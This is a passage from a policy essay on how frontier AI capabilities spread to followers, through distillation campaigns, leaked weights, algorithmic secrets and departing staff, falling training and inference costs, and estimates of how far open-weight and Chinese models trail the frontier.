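These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it describes and supports chip export controls. It argued that people wrongly treat Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when part of that progress came from American models. But the counts probably miss a good deal, because customers can also reach Claude through cloud companies, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises them not to share their prompts with the model's developer.

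Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators connected with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, another American think tank. That is more than Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies together.

In a White House memorandum of 23 April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported. The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American developers and exploring ways to hold the culprits accountable, according to The Next Web. It imposed no sanctions, but a bill that a House committee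 had advanced the day before would authorise them and create a public list of offenders, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.

The White House later accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on data from leading American laboratories, using banned chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire recounts in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The data allegedly came from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, too soon to have trained a leading model in between, according to the blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*.

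That is a good answer to the charge that K3 is simply a copy, because pre-training a model of that size and preparing it for release takes months. But 37 days is long enough to add answers from a new teacher model at the final stage of training, and MiniMax had needed only a day to start collecting such answers. China's government has taken a harder line than the companies. In September it threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

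### How much distillation explains

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) makes the strongest claim about the effect of this copying. It accuses six companies of running such campaigns and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The three American agencies argue this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

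The agencies' advisory lists 12 American models from which DeepSeek supposedly took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January. DeepSeek may have used these newer models to train later updates of its own, but then the advisory's dates are wrong, and the list can't show how DeepSeek first caught up with o1.

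Lambert used Anthropic's figures to estimate the amount of training data collected. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, with MiniMax collecting most of them. For comparison, the Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to tune its own open model, Olmo 3. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for the output of its mid-range models, the collected data would cost between $2 million and $6 million, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs to develop.

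For DeepSeek, the same assumptions give only 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI put at the size of the set of example answers used to train R1. CNAS argues that even a third of the three companies' total would far exceed that dataset, but the companies did not take equal shares. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share would make a negligible difference to its next model.

The volume of data is a crude measure of how much it helps a model. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, because the new data interacts badly with the old. He concludes that the data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training but is not a crucial factor in what the Chinese laboratories can do.

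*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives a technical reason to agree. A reasoning model makes its largest gains in reinforcement learning, when it attempts problems that a computer can check and learns from its own successes. Another model's answers are of little use at that stage, because the model has to learn from attempts it would actually make. They help just beforehand, by making the model good enough to succeed sometimes. Developers can also reach that point without another model's answers by having the model try each problem many times and training it on the attempts that worked, which uses more compute. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a base model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with odd habits.

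The same essay points out that American laboratories pay human experts billions of dollars to write down how they solve problems. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but copying from Claude is cheaper and easier. If that is right, cutting off access to American models would raise Chinese developers' costs and delay them while they built up a supply of human-written data, but it would not stop them.

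CNAS instead takes the same shortage of Chinese data suppliers as a sign that Chinese developers may depend on distillation. It also argues that well-run companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. That is a fair argument that distillation is useful, but a company would do it even if it saved only a few weeks.

Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, describe distillation as a serious threat to American security and recommend sanctions. Yet they too concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed", and that Chinese companies make advances of their own. They also worry that if Chinese models are partly built on American outputs, their test scores overstate China's independent ability. They compare this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans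 wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

Kratsios wrote in his memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they may appear to on select benchmarks. The next day, Lebovic (2026) published a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. His team had ten private tests in which a model had to find and exploit real software flaws, including one in the accounts system of a major American bank. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did better on these tests than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. Z.AI could not have trained its model on the answers because the flaws were not public.

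Ten tests in one field do not show that GLM-5.1 is the better model overall, and Lebovic found that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat it. But imitation alone would be unlikely to make a student model better than its teacher at finding unfamiliar flaws. Either Z.AI added something through its own reinforcement learning or data, or GLM-5.1 learned less from Claude than its accusers think. Lambert gives an American precedent. The smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time better than Claude Opus, largely, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

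A student model can therefore surpass a particular teacher, but that does not mean it can surpass the whole frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory with little compute can get more from it: inventing better methods, copying other laboratories' methods, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking the leaders. An effective ban on distillation would therefore slow the followers but not the leaders. It might even speed up the leaders by protecting the revenue that pays for their chips.

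Neither the three agencies nor CNAS nor SCSP estimates how many months distillation saves, though that would be the most useful figure, and Lambert doubts that it would be easy to measure. According to CNAS, researchers would have to train a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the developer keeps secret. Comparing test scores is no substitute. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and relatively badly at abstract puzzles, which could mean either that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or that they spent their limited compute on the skills that customers pay for.

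This evidence suggests that distillation is a quick, cheap way to acquire particular skills, especially the coding and tool use that MiniMax was after, but that "critical core" is an exaggeration. Distillation probably partly explains why Chinese models trail by months instead of longer, though nobody has shown that it explains most of this.

### Weights that get out

A follower that obtains the weights doesn't need to train anything. The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but thousands of people already had the files.

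Other developers immediately began to build on LLaMA's weights. On 10 March a programmer released free software that could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. Three days later, a group at Stanford presented Alpaca, which combined LLaMA's weights with distillation. The group had paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 example instructions and answers, and spent less than $100 on computing to train the smallest LLaMA on them. In a small comparison, Alpaca followed instructions about as well as one of OpenAI's commercial models, although its creators were concerned about how often it made things up. Stanford had obtained its copy of LLaMA legitimately, but hobbyists with the leaked files soon repeated the work at home.

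In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. The leak of the first version had therefore made models of this kind publicly available about four and a half months before Meta chose to. Meta might have waited longer without the leak, so the true effect could be larger.

Approved users are an obvious weak point, and the developer's own security matters less as more people hold a copy of the model. LLaMA was not the only case. In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a large model that turned out to belong to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said an overenthusiastic employee at an early customer had leaked it.

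Most public weights were released deliberately by their developers. Anyone can then run the model or train another model on its outputs, with full access to its probabilities and no account that anyone could close. CNAS expects this to multiply the effect of distillation from American models, because once one Chinese company has acquired a capability and published its weights, every other company can copy the capability from them. Countries that could not build such models themselves can do the same. Wildeford and Bearman cite a February 2026 analysis which found that Russian military developers were adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine.

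Publishing a model's weights permanently gives everyone that model's capabilities, but the developer can still withhold the next version. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* makes this point about Western companies that rely on Chinese models. These companies can keep running the versions they have without anyone's permission, but they would fall behind the frontier if China stopped publishing its strongest models, as Chinese officials have reportedly discussed.

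### Methods that fit in a sentence

Weights are easy to locate. They form a very large file that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. Algorithmic insights are much harder to guard because some are very short.

In 2022, DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. To get the best result from a given amount of compute, they should use about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained by that rule, outperformed its earlier model Gopher with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters. A rival could learn the rule from a single sentence in conversation and apply it to its next training run, whereas taking Chinchilla's weights would mean moving about a hundred gigabytes of data out of the company.

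*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways an outsider could get at a laboratory's algorithmic insights, in nine categories. These insights are in code, documents, messages and experimental results, on screens that visitors can read, and in the heads of researchers and executives. The experts consulted for the study thought that routes through people were highly feasible for every kind of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states. They worried about careless conversation and conference talks as well as deliberate spying.

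RAND defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of adversary:

- Levels 1 and 2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as giving staff access only to what they need.
- Level 3 adds formal classification of secrets, separated networks, checks on suppliers and a programme to detect insiders who steal.
- Levels 4 and 5, meant for highly capable states, could require isolated buildings with shielding against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

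The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. This reduces what any one leak can reveal, but it also hinders research, because someone stuck on a problem can't ask a colleague in another compartment who has already solved it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity at the top levels to be sharper for insights than for weights, since protecting insights affects people's daily conversations. They do not quantify the lost productivity.

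Algorithmic secrets are worth stealing because they save compute. Algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, so a rival that obtained a year of a leader's improvements could do the same work with about a third of the chips. In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls might triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, while American laboratories were leaking a threefold advantage in algorithms "all over the place".

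He also predicted that American laboratories would gain an advantage worth 10 to 100 times more compute if they kept their secrets, and that otherwise the key breakthroughs would reach China within one to two years. Chinese and open models did stay close, which fits his warning about leaks, but fits just as well if the secrets were worth less than he thought or if DeepSeek and others found equivalents themselves. We can't tell from his prediction which explanation is right, because he allowed for either outcome.

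### What employees take with them

Staff who leave a laboratory can take unwritten knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. A researcher who has spent a year on a training method knows dozens of approaches that don't work, which a newcomer would otherwise have to test.

The industry's history suggests that the knowledge departing staff take with them matters a great deal. Former OpenAI employees, including the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021, and within a few years it was competing with OpenAI to build the world's best model. Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind and Meta, where they had worked on Chinchilla and LLaMA. They started the company in the spring of 2023, and that December it released an open-weight model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on most standard tests. Money and talent also explain part of both companies'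 rapid success.

The law affects how quickly staff can move to a competitor. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, refuses to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Britain allows such contracts within limits, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff there not to work for a rival for up to a year. That is long enough for much of what a researcher knows to go out of date. Theft is rarer than staff changing jobs. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

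The only estimate that measures insiders' information advantage in months comes from a thought experiment by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, he imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he would learn over the next n months from public sources and industry gossip, and asks how large n would have to be for the ball to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. His answer is 2.5 months, close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

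This is a guess by one very well-connected outsider, who already hears a lot from friends at the laboratories. It also concerns information that helps make AI safe. Shlegeris considers training methods the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose, but a competitor would want them most. A rival's gain could be much larger than 2.5 months, or smaller if the rival already had an equivalent method.

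In Shlegeris's examples, the delay between developing a capability and revealing it varies. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months, from at least November 2023 until September 2024. DeepSeek published an equivalent four months after o1 was announced, but about 14 months after that November date. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the approach. If so, at least one very valuable secret stayed within the company despite the industry's reputation for leaking everything.

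He thinks insiders' advantage has since shrunk, because competition forces companies to release models soon after finishing them. The advantage could grow again if one company's AI sped up its research so much that the company felt safe keeping its best models to itself. Followers then couldn't distill those models' outputs and would have to rely on what they could learn from the company's staff.

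Of the restrictions on spread, only stricter secrecy would clearly slow the frontier as well. Aschenbrenner accepts that strong security might slow American research by around 10%, and considers this worthwhile if it keeps the results out of China. A 10% slowdown sets a laboratory back a little over a month each year. If leaks would otherwise save its rivals 2.5 months a year, secrecy still widens its lead. However, a single company has little reason to accept the slowdown when its closest competitors are nearby companies that have not agreed to slow down too.

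## Why a given capability gets cheaper, and the time this leaves for defence

Even perfect secrecy would not keep a capability inside one company for good, because other developers can eventually afford to train models that have it. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues collected. The cost fell because chips became cheaper and researchers found more efficient methods. Language models also became cheaper to train. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

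### Who gets a capability first

As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a developer can get a better model for the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose training a model with a new hacking skill would cost $300 million today, and the cost falls to a third each year. A large investor spends $100 million on each model, a mid-sized company $10 million and a small research group $100,000. The large investor gets the skill after one year, the company after about three and the group after a little over seven, without any of them copying another. But by the time the company catches up, the large investor's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $3 billion at the start, so it has probably found several newer skills.

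This example holds budgets constant and assumes everyone has the same methods. In reality, the leaders pull further ahead because they raise their spending faster than others, keep their best methods secret and, in some cases, design their own chips. Published weights narrow the gap by giving the small group the skill immediately.

The largest investor isn't always the first to reach a new capability. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, and a rule aimed at the biggest spenders would miss them. A large developer can also have a dangerous capability without knowing it. If its tests are poor, people may discover the capability only after release, when the developer has already lost some or all of its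 head start.

### The cost of a fixed capability

A simple formula describes the decline:

C(t) = C0 / r^t

C0 is the cost of training the first model with the capability, t is the number of years since then, and r is how many times cheaper the capability gets each year. The table starts from a training run that cost $100 million.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it costs $1 million |
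|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million | 6.6 years |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| 4 | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million | 3.3 years |
| 10 | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 | 2 years |

The last column comes from solving the formula for time. A developer with budget B has to wait

t = ln(C0/B) / ln(r)

The photograph classifier became about 3.8 times cheaper each year and GPT-3 about 3.2 times. An r of 3 also matches the usual estimate of algorithmic progress in pre-training, and cheaper chips raise r to about 4. A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers could cut costs even faster. The value of r matters greatly for planning a defence, since the wait for a million-dollar copy ranges from nearly seven years at the top of the table to two at the bottom.

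### What happens to a legal threshold

Falling chip prices don't weaken a law that sets its threshold by the number of training operations, but better algorithms do. Suppose the first model with a dangerous skill takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, three times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a second developer can train an equivalent model with 10^25 operations a year later, and developers after that can stay below the threshold. If the first model took ten times the threshold, regulators would have about two years before an equivalent could be trained below it.

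Regulators could keep track of the skill by cutting the compute threshold to a third of its previous level each year. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

Regulators who want to watch only the frontier have to raise the threshold rather than lower it. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 has to rise to 6.4 × 10^26 after three years, or it will cover a growing number of models behind the frontier. By then the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes for long, and it will soon serve neither if legislators don't update it.

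### The price of using a model

Even a downloaded model costs money to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly that cost falls. For each model, the study multiplied the tokens used on a test by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year for the models that offered the best value. The tests covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering, although the software estimate rests on only 21 prices.

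To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which carry little mark-up because any company can offer them. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed a threefold annual fall in price to better algorithms. On the science questions, the annual fall in price also varied widely, from 1.7-fold for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest, so a constant r is a rough average.

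Earlier estimates of how fast the cost falls ran as high as a thousandfold a year, but they tracked the price per token, which is a poor guide when reasoning models write far more tokens than their predecessors. The number of tokens can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. The first used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and the second used 5 million in December. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

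Some models are now small enough to run on a home computer, which matters for misuse because no company can monitor or cut off the user. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a small model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on graduate-level science questions in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier. But developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so Epoch AI thinks the lag in practical ability may be somewhat longer.

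A more recent forecast suggests a longer wait. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, to fit on a single gaming card in roughly 18 months. Large open models trail the closed frontier by about four months on average, so if GLM-5.2 is typical, a capability would take nearly two years to get from the frontier to a home computer.

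### Where the decline slows

New capabilities start out more expensive to use, even as old ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on a set of abstract puzzles. On the science questions, progress was about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant.

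High running costs give defenders some extra time. Epoch AI imagines a complex piece of software that an AI can first reproduce for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the job still costs $2,000 after two years. A criminal who has the weights may have to wait for the price to fall before using them on many targets, though a government would not. The wait grows if new capabilities start at higher prices. If the starting price triples each year and every capability then gets ten times cheaper annually, each year's new capability takes almost six months longer than the last to reach any given price.

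The fall in cost may also slow. Epoch AI points out that models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle, and they do disproportionately well on the benchmarks used to measure the trend.

Some algorithmic improvements help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. Other changes, such as a better procedure for adjusting the weights, reduced compute by about the same proportion at every scale. So there is no single r for all capabilities, and the compute needed may fall faster for demanding capabilities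 than for easy ones. If later methods also help most at large scale, r could fall as a capability ages, because the training run needed to reach it shrinks and each new method would reduce compute by a smaller proportion.

None of these limits reverses the trend.

### Making the buffer longer

Toner's adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's arrival and its spread, is usually much shorter than the waits in the cost table. A criminal doesn't need to pay for a training run if a well-funded developer catches up and publishes its model's weights. Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models in 2026 is therefore a better guide to the buffer than the years training takes to become cheap.

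Toner gives two ways to lengthen the time available for defence. Developers and governments can delay wide availability, for example by keeping frontier models private for a time. They can also get better at forecasting, since defenders can begin work before a capability exists if they have good evidence that it is coming. Suppose tests give six months' warning of a new hacking skill, and an open model matches it four months after it appears. Defenders then have ten months to prepare. Delaying the open model by three months would give them thirteen. A full year's warning would instead give them sixteen, without restricting anyone's access.

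AI companies already do some of this forecasting by running trials in which novices attempt biology tasks with and without a model's help. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. She suggests using the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and building new AI abilities into defensive software first. Anthropic tried something similar by giving Mythos Preview to companies that maintain critical software.

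Defenders may also have better models than attackers because of the performance effect. In software, they can use a frontier model to find flaws before attackers find them with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in biology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

### The case for stricter nonproliferation

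That asymmetry is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that attackers have the advantage both in biology and against critical infrastructure. A virus multiplies faster than scientists can develop a treatment. An attacker needs only one software flaw that the defenders missed, and a power company may leave flaws unfixed for years or decades because it can't interrupt service or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

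Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each sale, inspectors would check that chips were in their declared locations, and chips could disable themselves after crossing a forbidden border. Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated staff, and check the identity of customers who wanted dangerous capabilities for legitimate research. Countries would also agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skill of an expert virologist.

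Toner criticises this plan as indefinite containment, which is a little unfair. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives governments time to make society more resilient, including by stockpiling protective equipment. That is close to Toner's own position. But they set no date for lifting the restrictions, and their ban on publishing virologist models looks permanent.

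Their case for tracking chips is weakest over the long run. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. This is good evidence that compute makes models better, but not that a particular skill will always need the same amount of compute. At an r of 4, inspectors who began by watching $100 million training runs would have to watch $1.6 million runs three years later.

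The ban on publishing weights would work better. If every capable developer obeyed it and nobody stole the weights, a group with $1 million would have to wait until it could train the model itself. For a capability that first cost $100 million, the wait would be about three years at an r of 4, or two years at an r of 10, instead of a few months. The extra time would help vaccine developers a great deal. However, the wait would end for everybody if one developer published an equivalent model. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would cooperate out of self-interest, as Russia did when the United States helped it secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open models, so the ban would achieve little without China.

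### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues for preparing society. It divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

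A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't trust them (remedy). All three measures work whichever model the criminal used and wherever it came from.

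Adaptation also interferes less with legitimate users. A filter that blocks questions about viruses hinders medical students as well as terrorists, while screening DNA orders mainly affects people who try to buy dangerous sequences. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, and they still see a role for rules aimed at the most advanced systems. Restrictions can provide time to adapt, but the delay is of little use if nobody prepares during it.

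Toner warns that the time may still be too short. If AI advances very quickly, governments could face several new kinds of attack at once, during an economic upheaval or an international crisis. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no time to prepare.

Some defences take years. A software company can fix a browser within a four-month buffer, but a damaged electrical transformer can take years to replace. An electricity company that wants spares in time has to order them long before an open model can attack the grid, and probably before any model can.

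## How far followers trail the frontier, and why the estimates differ

The time defenders have before anyone can download a capability depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Estimates of this lag for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag, and the basic calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

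### Working out one lag

A follower's lag is the time between its release and that of the first leading model to score at least as high. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It has 152.0 points in the ECI data that Epoch AI used on 1 September. The frontier stood at 150.3 points in October 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November. GLM-5.2 came out 210 days after Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of 6.9 months.

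The scores are estimates, and GLM-5.2's 90% interval runs from 150.2 to 154.0, so its one-point deficit to Gemini 3 Pro may not reflect a real difference. If the two models are equal, the first model to beat GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, and the lag is 6.1 months. GPT-5.2 Pro scored three points more than GLM-5.2, but their intervals also overlap slightly. If that counts as a tie too, the lag runs from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and is 4.3 months.

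The estimate also depends on the date it is made, because the lag grows daily until the follower releases a better model. On 15 July the best Chinese model in the same data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, 7.1 months behind. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September no Chinese model in the data had beaten K3, and the lag had risen to 5.9 months. Headlines tend to appear when the lag is shortest. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), for example, appeared the day after K3's announcement.

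### The main estimates

Averaging over a longer period avoids this problem. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 ECI points. In May 2026 it repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The increase is well within the first estimate's margin of error, and the method had also changed, from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

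For Chinese models, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap came at the start, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the Chinese and open-weight averages differ partly because Meta's Llama models, which are American, kept the open-weight lag down in the early years. The Chinese comparison also treated two models as tied only if they were within one point of each other, while the open-weight comparison treated them as tied if the difference was not statistically significant.

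The US government makes its own estimates by testing models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That makes the lag six months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind.

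CAISI combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In CAISI's method, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the method accounts for difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took different tests. Solving half of a hard set can show more ability than solving most of an easy one. The ECI works in much the same way.

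The newest figures are for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October).

### Why eight points came to four months

Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close (8/14 of a year), but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months.

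Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treated ties. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To decide this, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that is probably weaker can easily pass. The gap in points makes no such allowance because it is the difference between the best estimates of the two models' scores.

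Without the allowance, when an open model must have the higher score, Epoch AI reports an average lag of six months. The 5% rule therefore removes two months, in which the frontier rises by about 2.3 points. The remaining month is within the margin of error, because the 90% interval for the gap starts at 7 points, which is exactly six months at 14 points a year.

An open model could plausibly have caught up with the frontier after four months, and probably has after six. Six months is the better estimate of how far open models trail, but a power company that wants to be safe should plan for four.

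### Public and private tests

An analysis from the spring of 2026 compared how far open models trailed closed ones on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, and eight private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret. It measured the time between the first closed model passing a given score, such as 40%, and the first open model passing it. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

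The most likely reason is that developers of open models train harder for the public tests. Even without training on the answers, they can build thousands of practice tasks that resemble the benchmark, which raises the score more than it raises general ability.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails the frontier differ. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in April and May, so by Z.ai's account the model was at most two months behind. CAISI tested it on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged it significantly weaker on this test than even Opus 4.6, which was then more than four months old.

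Private tests may exaggerate the lag somewhat. Test owners often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which may have helped its models reach high scores early. But hosting cannot explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two other tests.

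The gap may be larger on real work than on either kind of test, since even private benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to check. *DAYJOB*, a set of results from Surge AI, which sells training data, includes a test of judgement in software design. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17% and the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 51%. However, new models from Google and Meta scored only 16%, so the test shows Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of everybody else rather than America ahead of China.

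### The choice of scale

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag depend heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 measured the lag in three ways. On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Lines fitted through all the record-setting models of each country gave 6.1 months. On a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months.

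The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, according to scaling01. K3 does best on those tasks. On the FrontierMath test, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Someone choosing a model for everyday office work may reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index, but it is a poor guide to when difficult new capabilities will spread.

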